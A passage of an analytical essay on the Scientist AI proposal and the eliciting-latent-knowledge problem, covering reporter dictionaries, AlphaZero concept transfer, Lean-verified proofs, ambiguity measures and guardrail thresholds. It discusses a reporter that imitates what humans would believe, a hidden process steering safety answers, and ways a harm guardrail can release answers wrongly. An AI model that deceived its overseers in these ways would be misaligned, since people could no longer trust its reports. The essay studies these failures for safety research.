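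But this only moves the problem into the posterior. On one hypothesis, the variable named "The diamond is in the vault" tracks the diamond, and on another it tracks what well-informed people would conclude about the diamond. If all the records fit both, their relative probability depends on the prior. A Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would then be honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense, but might still give the human simulator's answer.

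### Making the teacher right by changing the dictionary

Even a reporter that always translates from the network's internal state could go wrong. It needs a dictionary that links words to parts of the network. If the only feedback comes from a human teacher, training will favor any dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true, and there may be many.

Suppose a network has a million units that switch on and off, and the teacher has answered a yes-or-no question about the diamond in ten situations. If each unit behaved like a series of coin tosses, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten answers. About 977 units would match by accident, and a reporter could link "the diamond is in the room" to any of them. With 40 answers, it is very unlikely that any single unit would match them all by accident. But a million units form about 500 billion pairs, and a reporter might say "yes"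 whenever the two units in a particular pair agree. The chance that at least one pair matches all 40 answers by accident is still more than one in three.

More answers would eventually eliminate the accidental matches. They wouldn't eliminate a unit that tracks whether people will see a diamond, because that unit matches the teacher every time. They also wouldn't eliminate a reporter that picks a new dictionary for each question, because it could work out what the teacher would say and then assign the words to whichever parts of the network make that answer true. This is easier than it sounds, because the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in a standard formal language is true on some interpretation.

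Scrambled dictionaries are more dangerous than the shifts of reference that make "Mars" refer to Mercury. Those shifts preserve the truth value of every sentence, but a scrambled dictionary only has to preserve the truth of the sentences the teacher has used.

Requiring one fixed, fairly simple dictionary would exclude the most extreme cases. Requiring the answers to be logically consistent would exclude others, but Farquhar and colleagues found that features that have nothing to do with knowledge can pass consistency tests. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski (2022) considers a more demanding test, in which the reporter also has to alter the predictive model so that it reasons as if something else had happened. When asked what would follow if the camera had failed, the reporter has to change the relevant part of the model, and its other answers should change to match. Demski also explains that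 a bad reporter could pass by using one part of the network as a notepad for the requested changes, then simulating how a person would answer given those notes.

Demski connects the problem with the philosophers' radical interpreter, who knows all the facts needed to work out what a language means but doesn't yet understand the language. The people questioning the vault's reporter are in a worse position, because they don't know where the diamond is. Davidson's principle of charity is also risky here, because an interpreter who presumed that the network's beliefs mostly agree with human beliefs would tend to choose the human simulator's answers, even when the network had noticed something people missed.

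### A fact that training fails to select

None of this establishes Quine's stronger claim that there is no fact to find. There is a fact about where the diamond in the vault is, and there may also be one about what each part of the network represents. But the training answers don't single out the part we want. This is underdetermination, and a different kind of evidence might remove it.

In a variation on a case that Christiano and colleagues discuss, the robber hides the theft with a fake screen that will rip a week later. One unit tracks whether the diamond is in the room, and another tracks whether people currently believe it is. The two units give the same answers in training, but researchers could tell them apart by switching each one by hand and seeing how the predicted video changes. Switching the diamond unit should change what the camera shows behind the ripped screen, while switching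 the belief unit should affect whether anyone calls the police but not what is on the pedestal.

Real networks are unlikely to store this information so neatly. A network might spread it over thousands of units, or make accurate predictions without anything that corresponds to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that forecasts society using principles that never mention what individual people believe or want. If we asked such a system what a particular voter believed, there might be no single best way to translate its internal state into an answer. The question would still have an answer, because the voter would have beliefs, but the network might not contain that answer in a form a translator could look up directly.

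Christiano and colleagues believe there should be a correct reporter, and that people might recognize the right correspondence once they saw it. This is reasonable, but nobody has proved it. Quine would presumably have asked what makes that correspondence correct, apart from our finding it natural. Someone guarding a diamond would only need the correspondence to keep giving the right answer when screens ripped and auditors arrived.

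### The Scientist AI reply

Bengio and colleagues discuss this problem. Their design uses natural-language sentences to name things whether or not anyone has observed them. A user can ask what a guard would say about the diamond and, separately, ask in factual syntax whether the diamond is in the vault. The human simulator's answer is an answer to the first question, so a difference between the two answers could serve as a warning.

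The system also has to use these sentences in its reasoning. To explain a piece of evidence, the Explainer proposes unobserved statements, such as "Someone placed a screen in front of the camera". The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and the final prediction depends on those probabilities. Training then adjusts the probabilities according to how well the statements help explain the data. A plausible explanation that didn't support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent with each other, which the training objective penalizes.

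This improves on a reporter that only has to give answers its teacher accepts. Suppose the data cover 1,000 inspections of vaults, and in ten of them the guards said the diamond was there but a jeweler later found a fake. Those ten cases are strong evidence against treating "The diamond is in the vault" as a statement about what guards believe. But the variable could still track what the best-informed person would eventually conclude, because the jeweler is such a person. That hypothesis differs from the hypothesis that the variable tracks whether the diamond is there only in cases where no jeweler has ever detected the fake, so data from past inspections can't distinguish the two.

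Bengio and colleagues say the problem is only partially mitigated. A network may have beliefs it can't put into sentences, and it could in principle also contain a hidden process that produces coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that their safety guarantee holds despite this possibility. To cause serious harm, such a process would have to distort many answers in a coordinated way, which would move the Predictor measurably away from the posterior, and they expect training to produce such Predictors only rarely.

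That argument applies better to a scheming system than to a misinterpreted word. If a Predictor had learned the wrong sense of "The diamond is in the vault", its errors would be coordinated even without a hidden goal, because they would occur wherever people are fooled. If the posterior contained the same misreading, the Predictor could make all of those errors without deviating from the posterior. The safety guarantee, like epistemic caution, only compares the Predictor with the posterior, so it doesn't cover this case. Withholding uncertain answers wouldn't help either, unless the system had some uncertainty about what the variable stands for.

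### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Machines have played chess better than the best humans for decades, so chess is a good place to look for knowledge that people lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network. This suggests that some concepts are useful enough that very different learners find them independently.

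Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had rejected, and searched for a list of numbers, v, that satisfied

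v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the network's activations in the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those in a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high value of v · z would then indicate that the concept is present. Among the lists that met these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. They also searched for concepts that AlphaZero's preferred continuation avoids, by reversing the inequality.

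They then kept only the candidate concepts that met two conditions. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that another AI program improved faster at the relevant positions after seeing examples of it. It also had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. They had chosen which layers of the network to search by comparing activations from 17,184 positions. In two of the later layers, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than those from grandmasters' games.

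In one example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened Black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found such concepts hard to name without oversimplifying, and loosely described this one as maneuvers that span the board.

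In the final test, four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve positions based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and then tried again. Afterward they were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments indicated that they understood and appreciated its plans. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues wrote in their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, that the results "show" an improvement, while the 2025 article uses the more cautious "suggest". The caution seems right, since there were only four players and some of the gain could have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle.

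The study is still encouraging, because people apparently learned an unnamed concept from inside a superhuman system. The researchers found it by examining the network, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their method. But they had removed every concept that another program couldn't learn, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could understand. A grandmaster who finds the same moves as AlphaZero may also be using a somewhat different concept, and the difference would appear only in positions nobody has tried.

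Chess also has an advantage over the vault. The rules determine who has won, so anyone who doubts AlphaZero's plan can play it out against a strong opponent and see whether it works, even if they don't yet understand why it would.

### A proof that nobody has to read

Mathematics provides an even clearer case. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had gone unproved for more than 160 years. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the maintainers of Lean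 and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the next day.

A person reading one line per second without a break would need more than six months to get through 17 million lines. The question, by contrast, fits into a sentence. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes a complex number s and returns another complex number:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2

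There is even an equivalent version that needs only ordinary numbers. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n greater than 1,

(sum of the divisors of n) < H + eᴴ × ln H

where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.3. Anyone with a calculator can check this for one number at a time. The proof establishes it for all of them.

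So a question can be clear even when its answer is far beyond what people could have found or comfortably read. Nobody needs to know what Claude's network represents, or whether Claude is honest, because the proof can be checked without trusting the system that produced it.

Lean verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Small mistakes in the statement matter a great deal. Without the exception for the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, it would be false. If someone had defined ζ by its best-known formula, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and considered only the values of s for which that sum converges absolutely, the statement would be true but easy to prove, because ζ has no zeros there, and Lean would accept the proof even though it didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis.

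Mathematicians can catch such mistakes because the statement is short and uses definitions they have long worked with. If it were a million lines long, they would have to trust the system's account of what it had proved, and they would face the problem of the vault again.

Programmers can state precisely what it means for a program to sort a list, and a computer can then check a proof that it always does so, however complicated the program is. It is much harder to state formally that a program contains nothing its owner would object to. A proof about the diamond would need a formal description of the vault, the camera and everything a robber might do to them, and someone would have to judge whether that description was complete.

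## How much ambiguity would remain, and how should a system report it?

A mathematician can compare one formal statement with the theorem it should express, but nobody can do this for every question people ask a truth-inferring system. Its builders therefore need some idea of how often an answer depends on which interpretation is chosen, and users need to know when the answer to their own question does.

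### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

A system that reports a probability of 0.45 may be unsure about the world, about what the question means, or about both. We can separate these using entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If p is the probability of "yes", the entropy of the answer in bits is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

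Residual ambiguity is the part of this uncertainty that comes from not knowing which reading the person intends. To calculate it, we take the entropy of the averaged answer and subtract the average entropy of the answers within each reading:

residual ambiguity = H(average answer) − average of H(answer on each reading)

Both averages weight each reading by its probability. The result is the mutual information between the reading and the answer. It measures how much we should expect to learn about the answer by finding out which reading the person intends.

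The table applies the formula to three questions, using invented probabilities.

| Question | Probability of "yes" on each reading | Reported probability | Total uncertainty | Residual ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 30 units a safe dose? | 1 on the wide reading (weight 0.45), 0 on the narrow one (weight 0.55) | 0.45 | 0.99 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Will it rain in Montreal tomorrow? | 0.45 on every reading | 0.45 | 0.99 bits | 0 bits |
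| Will there be a recession next year? | 0.8 by the two-quarter rule (weight 0.5), 0.1 by the committee's approach (weight 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.99 bits | 0.40 bits |

The system reports the same number in both cases, but the user should respond differently to each. Better weather data would reduce the uncertainty about rain, while the person who asked about the dose need only clarify the question.

The measure ignores differences in meaning that don't affect the answer, such as the difference between rabbits and rabbit stages. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) uses a stricter standard, on which communication succeeds to the extent that the listener recovers the speaker's intended meaning. That standard suits a theory of language, but a builder who wants to know which answers are at risk can use the looser measure.

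Its main weakness is that the weights may come from the system itself. If a system wrongly rules out the reading a user intends, the formula gives 0 bits, the same as for a perfectly clear question. A low score is reliable only if someone has checked the weights independently, for example by asking users what they meant.

A builder also can't calculate how much ambiguity remains from the single number the Predictor returns. The builder would need a separate query for each reading, worded so that only that reading fits, and another query about what the user probably means. This works for readings that somebody can state.

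### Why an average can mislead

If 2% of the questions a system gets are like the one about the safe dose and the rest are perfectly clear, its average residual ambiguity is 0.02 × 0.99, or about 0.02 bits. A second system could have the same average if every question had two equally likely readings that gave probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58. Few users would notice the ambiguity in the second system, but the first system's answers to one question in 50 would be useless without clarification.

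The average also depends on which questions we count. If the ambiguous questions make up 2% of a test but 20% of what people ask, the average rises to about 0.2 bits.

Bits also don't measure how much a wrong interpretation would matter. Suppose "bluecap" is the local name for an edible mushroom in one valley and a poisonous one in the next. The evidence gives a 55% chance that the person asking means the edible kind. Missing a good meal is a loss of 1, and eating a poisonous mushroom is a loss of 1,000.

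- If the system reports 0.55, a sensible person leaves the mushroom alone. The expected cost is 0.55 × 1 = 0.55.
- If the system confidently answers that bluecaps are edible, the person eats it. The expected cost is 0.45 × 1,000 = 450.

The evidence has 0.99 bits of ambiguity in both cases. This ambiguity does a great deal of damage when the system hides it, but little when the person knows about it. In a pub quiz, where a wrong answer loses one point, even the confident misreading would lose less than half a point on average.

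Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and, for 20 ambiguous ones, confidently picks a reading that has a 45% chance of being wrong. If 19 of the 20 are quiz questions and one is about bluecaps, the bluecap question accounts for 98% of the expected harm. A builder should therefore weight questions by how often people ask them and how much harm a misreading would do, and report the worst cases separately.

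### What could we use to estimate the rate?

Several kinds of test bear on how common ambiguity is, although none measures it directly.

In an inference task, people read two sentences and judge whether the second follows from the first. Suppose the first is "Anna bought a few chairs" and the second is "Anna bought fewer than six chairs". If 60 people out of 100 say the second follows, the entropy of the pooled answers is 0.97 bits. This could mean 60 people use "a few" in one way and 40 in another. It could also mean each person is unsure and would say yes six times out of ten if asked repeatedly.

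Asking the same people again would separate these explanations. The formula for residual ambiguity, with people in place of readings, gives 0.97 bits if each person always gives the same answer and 0 bits if everyone is equally torn. Even a steady disagreement might not be about the meaning of "a few", because people may differ over how strictly to take "follows".

Agreement doesn't prove that people share a single reading. Physicists before Einstein would have agreed about nearly every ordinary sentence containing "mass", and two people can use a word differently for years without encountering a case that reveals the difference. Disagreement on inference tasks can therefore overstate or understate the remaining ambiguity.

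Other tests give a model sentences known to have several readings and check whether it detects the ambiguity. They don't measure how common ambiguity is, because the test's authors decide how many ambiguous sentences to include. Suppose a model flags 90% of ambiguous questions and 5% of clear ones. If 20 of every 1,000 real questions are ambiguous, it will flag 18 of them, along with 49 clear ones. Only 27% of its warnings will be right, so users may learn to ignore them. These tests also don't measure whether a model detects readings that their authors didn't think of.

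Translating informal mathematics into formal statements is closer to what a truth-inferring system does, because a wrong translation can turn a true claim into a false one. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. In ordinary arithmetic, n − 1 < n for every natural number n. A careless translation that uses Lean's subtraction for natural numbers makes this claim false, because when n = 0 it becomes 0 < 0.

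Mathematicians who see this mistake will usually agree at once about what the original claim meant. An error rate in formalization therefore mostly measures failures to find a reading that experts agree on, rather than residual ambiguity, where the evidence leaves the reading open. We also can't apply the rate directly to politics or medicine. Mathematical terms have unusually precise definitions, which makes translation easier, but Lean also requires details that ordinary conversation can leave out.

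A direct estimate would start with a random sample of real questions. Researchers could show each asker the candidate readings, ask which one they meant, and record whether the answers differ. If none of 300 sampled questions were ambiguous, the researchers could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. They would have to sample rare, high-stakes questions separately, since a sample of 300 might contain none. Asking people which reading they meant would also be more reliable than letting them judge whether a question needs explaining, given how much people overestimate the number of others who share their concepts.

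### Showing ambiguity in the answer

The harmful mistake in the mushroom example is a confident misreading. Semantic coverage, the Scientist AI requirement that a system not confidently exclude the intended reading, is meant to prevent this, so the answer about bluecaps should be close to 0.55.

The definition doesn't specify how little weight counts as confident exclusion. Bengio and colleagues use an explicit threshold for epistemic caution, which concerns overconfidence relative to the posterior, and anyone testing semantic coverage would need to choose one too. A limit of 1% might be reasonable for answering a quiz, but not for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

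A report that gives only the uncertainty is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues describe using the Predictor as a classifier that answers True, False or Unknown, depending on how close the probability is to 1 or 0. It would answer Unknown to all three questions in the first table, although one of them has a definite answer on each reading.

The system can also decline to answer. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns the symbol "noprediction". Declining is sensible here, but a user who got the same symbol for an innocent question couldn't tell whether the system had found the question dangerous or only one reading of it.

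A more useful report would include each reading that changes the answer. In the safe-dose example, the system could answer yes if "safe" means below 50 units and no if it means below 10, and give a slightly higher probability to the narrower meaning. It wouldn't need to distinguish readings that lead to the same answer, so the list should usually be short.

The system should also reserve some probability for unlisted readings. Suppose one reading with a weight of 0.5 makes the answer certainly yes, another with a weight of 0.4 makes it certainly no, and unlisted readings hold the remaining 0.1. The probability of "yes" is then between 0.5 and 0.6, and the system should report that range. The right amount to reserve is hard to know, but it should be larger for new words and unfamiliar situations.

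This kind of report needs only a small addition to the Scientist AI design, which already lets the system return the unobserved statements behind an answer. One such statement could be "The user means 'below 10 units' by 'safe'". The Predictor can only estimate whether a statement about someone's intention is true, but the user can quickly confirm it.

### A safety check with two readings

The guardrail in Scientist AI uses the same Predictor, so ambiguity affects which answers it releases. In the earlier case, an answer has a 0.001 probability of causing "severe harm" on a narrow reading of those words and 0.2 on a broad one. If the narrow reading has a weight of 0.9, the average is about 0.021. A guardrail with a simple limit of 0.01 would block the answer, but would allow it if it used only the more likely reading.

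| Weight of the broad reading | Average probability of harm | Decision with a limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.021 | Block |
| 0.05 | 0.011 | Block |
| 0.04 | 0.009 | Release |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | Release |

The guardrail releases the answer if the broad reading's weight falls below about 4.5%. Semantic coverage matters for safety because, if the Predictor has nearly ruled out the broad reading without good reason, the guardrail will release the answer with no sign that anything is wrong.

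In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that when a statement about harm has several interpretations, the system's prediction moves away from 0 and 1, so it will probably reject the request. That holds in the example above, but not in general. If the broad reading has a weight of 0.4 and its probability of harm is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the average is 0.0086. The guardrail then releases an answer that it would have blocked if the broad reading had a weight of 1. Averaging protects against an unlikely reading only when the probability of harm on that reading is far above the limit.

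Bengio and colleagues' actual rule has no fixed limit on the probability of harm. Its threshold applies to the increase in the logarithm of the odds:

increase = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

If the probability of harm without an answer is 0.001 on both readings, the odds rise about 21-fold, as before, and the increase is about 3.1.

The averaging over readings comes before the logarithm, and this order matters. If a designer instead calculated the increase on each reading and averaged the results, the narrow reading would contribute nothing and the broad one would contribute 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55. That corresponds to odds only 1.7 times higher, which many guardrails would allow. Two systems with the same beliefs about the readings could therefore make opposite decisions.

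Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose the broad reading has a weight of 0.04, as in the third row of the table, and the system releases 50 such answers, each with an independent risk of severe harm on either reading. Severe harm is then almost certain on the broad reading, and its overall probability is about 9%. Bengio and colleagues recognize that answers that are acceptable individually could together carry an unacceptable risk, and they assume or require a separate check on the system's overall behavior.

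### What caution costs

If a tenth of harmless requests have a dangerous reading with enough weight to trigger the guardrail, people lose help with those requests. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the threshold as a choice for society about how much risk to accept for each kind of harm. A lower threshold would prevent some accidents but block more harmless requests.

Asking for clarification can recover some of the lost answers, depending on whose words are unclear. If the user's question is ambiguous, the user can settle it, although someone with bad intentions may pick whichever reading gets an answer. If the designers' description of harm is ambiguous, the user shouldn't choose its meaning. The designers can reduce this ambiguity in advance by replacing "severe harm" with a list of specific injuries or a level of treatment that a patient needs. They would have to do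 this only once for each description, and it would make every later check clearer.

Withholding an answer can also cause harm. Suppose a nurse asks about an antidote, and the probability of serious harm to the patient is 0.021 if the system answers and 0.05 if it doesn't. A fixed limit of 0.01 would block the answer and leave the patient at greater risk. The rule that compares the two probabilities would release it, because answering makes harm less likely. Even so, Bengio and colleagues say that their framework assumes withholding is the conservative option, and that situations where it carries risk need a separate analysis.

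### Semantic coverage is an assumption

Bengio and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that a trained Predictor will have semantic coverage on the relevant statements with enough data and computation. They count a Predictor as accurate only if it approaches the posterior, covers the intended readings and is epistemically cautious, and their argument for accuracy takes the second condition directly from this assumption. They support the assumption only with informal arguments, including the one about compression and the language skills of existing models.

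At the end of 2025, Bengio gave a talk titled *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. Asked by an audience member which part of the research program might prove hardest, Bengio (2025) raised the possibility that the meaning of an unobserved variable could drift. He said he had arguments that this shouldn't happen, but couldn't completely rule it out.

Bengio and colleagues also apply their argument about coordinated errors to drifting meanings. Their example of a mental-health chatbot suggests that they expect such coordination to be very rare. To harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, a guardrail would have to make 10,000 dangerous misjudgments. If each had an independent 1% chance of occurring, the probability that all would occur is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

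They say this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. As with the diamond in the vault, one misread word can cause many errors together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the Predictor takes "severe harm" to mean only harm that needs hospital treatment. This misreading could make it approve all 10,000 turns of a conversation that slowly makes people worse without putting them in hospital. The probability of it approving every turn would then be about 1%.

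They reply that a Predictor whose meanings had drifted toward harm would generally break rules about paraphrase, entailment and contradiction, and that training penalizes breaking them. This is plausible for a strange meaning built from exceptions, but less convincing for "needs hospital treatment", which is a coherent and fairly common way to understand "severe".

### Tests of meaning

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests for a finished system.

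| Test | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase and translation | Ask whether water boils at a lower temperature in La Paz, then reword the question or ask it in French | A meaning that depends on particular words or one language |
| Entailment and contradiction | Check that "Something is in the vault" is at least as probable as "The diamond is in the vault" | Variables that ignore the logical connections between statements |
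| Minimal pairs | Compare "Bluecaps are edible" with "The field guide stated that bluecaps are edible" | A system that confuses a claim with a report of it |
| New domains | Ask factual questions about history, where the training data held mostly records of what people said | A factual syntax that works only for subjects with measurements |

The two statements in a minimal pair differ as little as possible. If the field guide is known to contain a misprint about bluecaps, the probability that the guide contains the claim should be close to 1, and the probability that the claim is true should be much lower.

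These tests would catch many failures, including most of the strange readings that people worry about. But a Predictor that used the wrong one of the two readings of "safe dose" could still pass every test in the table. Rewording "safe" as "harmless" doesn't help, because people who disagree about one word will probably disagree about the other in the same way. A French translation has the same problem. On both readings, any dose smaller than a safe one is also safe, and no dose can be both safe and unsafe, so testing for these properties doesn't help either.

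An entailment test could separate the readings if it included the claim that a safe dose is always below 10 units, which follows on the narrow reading but not on the wide one. But the test writer must first decide which answer is correct. The test would then check whether the system uses "safe" as the writer does, which is useful if the writer has found out what users mean.

Some other rival readings would also pass. Shifted reference passes every test, but it is harmless because it never changes an answer. On a more worrying reading, statements track what the best-informed people would conclude. This reading passes the minimal pairs because it doesn't depend on any single source being reliable, and it passes the logical tests as long as those people would reason consistently.

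A reading can also be wrong only in places nobody has tested. If a misreading affects one sentence in 1,000, a test of 1,000 random sentences has a 37% chance of missing it, and lowering that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 sentences. Testers could do better by concentrating on disputed words and dangerous subjects. They should also keep some tests in reserve, because if builders retrain the system until it passes, it may have learned only to pass those tests.

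In the 2025 talk, Bengio suggested another check: comparing what the variables mean with how an ordinary language model interprets the same sentences. Such a model has learned the usual senses of words from an enormous amount of text, so the comparison should expose a Predictor that reads "lower" as "higher" in sentences about mountains. The comparison has to be about meaning rather than truth, because the Predictor may be working as intended when the two systems disagree about whether a popular belief is correct. The systems may also agree on a contested word only because they learned the same reading from similar text.

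### Where the testing stands

The July 2026 paper leaves stress-testing its assumptions about meaning to future work, and LawZero's plain-language account also says the proposal's assumptions would benefit from such tests. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as something researchers were building. Direct evidence about its semantic coverage will have to come from trained models.

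Bengio told 80,000 Hours about plans for small-scale experiments that would either fine-tune an existing language model on the reorganized data or train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch. The main aim is to show that the method makes models more honest without making them less capable.

For questions about meaning, fine-tuning an existing model is less informative than training one from scratch. The existing model has already learned how people use words, so good results wouldn't show that a Predictor could learn this from the sorted records alone. Training from scratch would test that directly, but if a small model failed, the researchers would have to work out whether the method was at fault or the model was too small to learn the language well.
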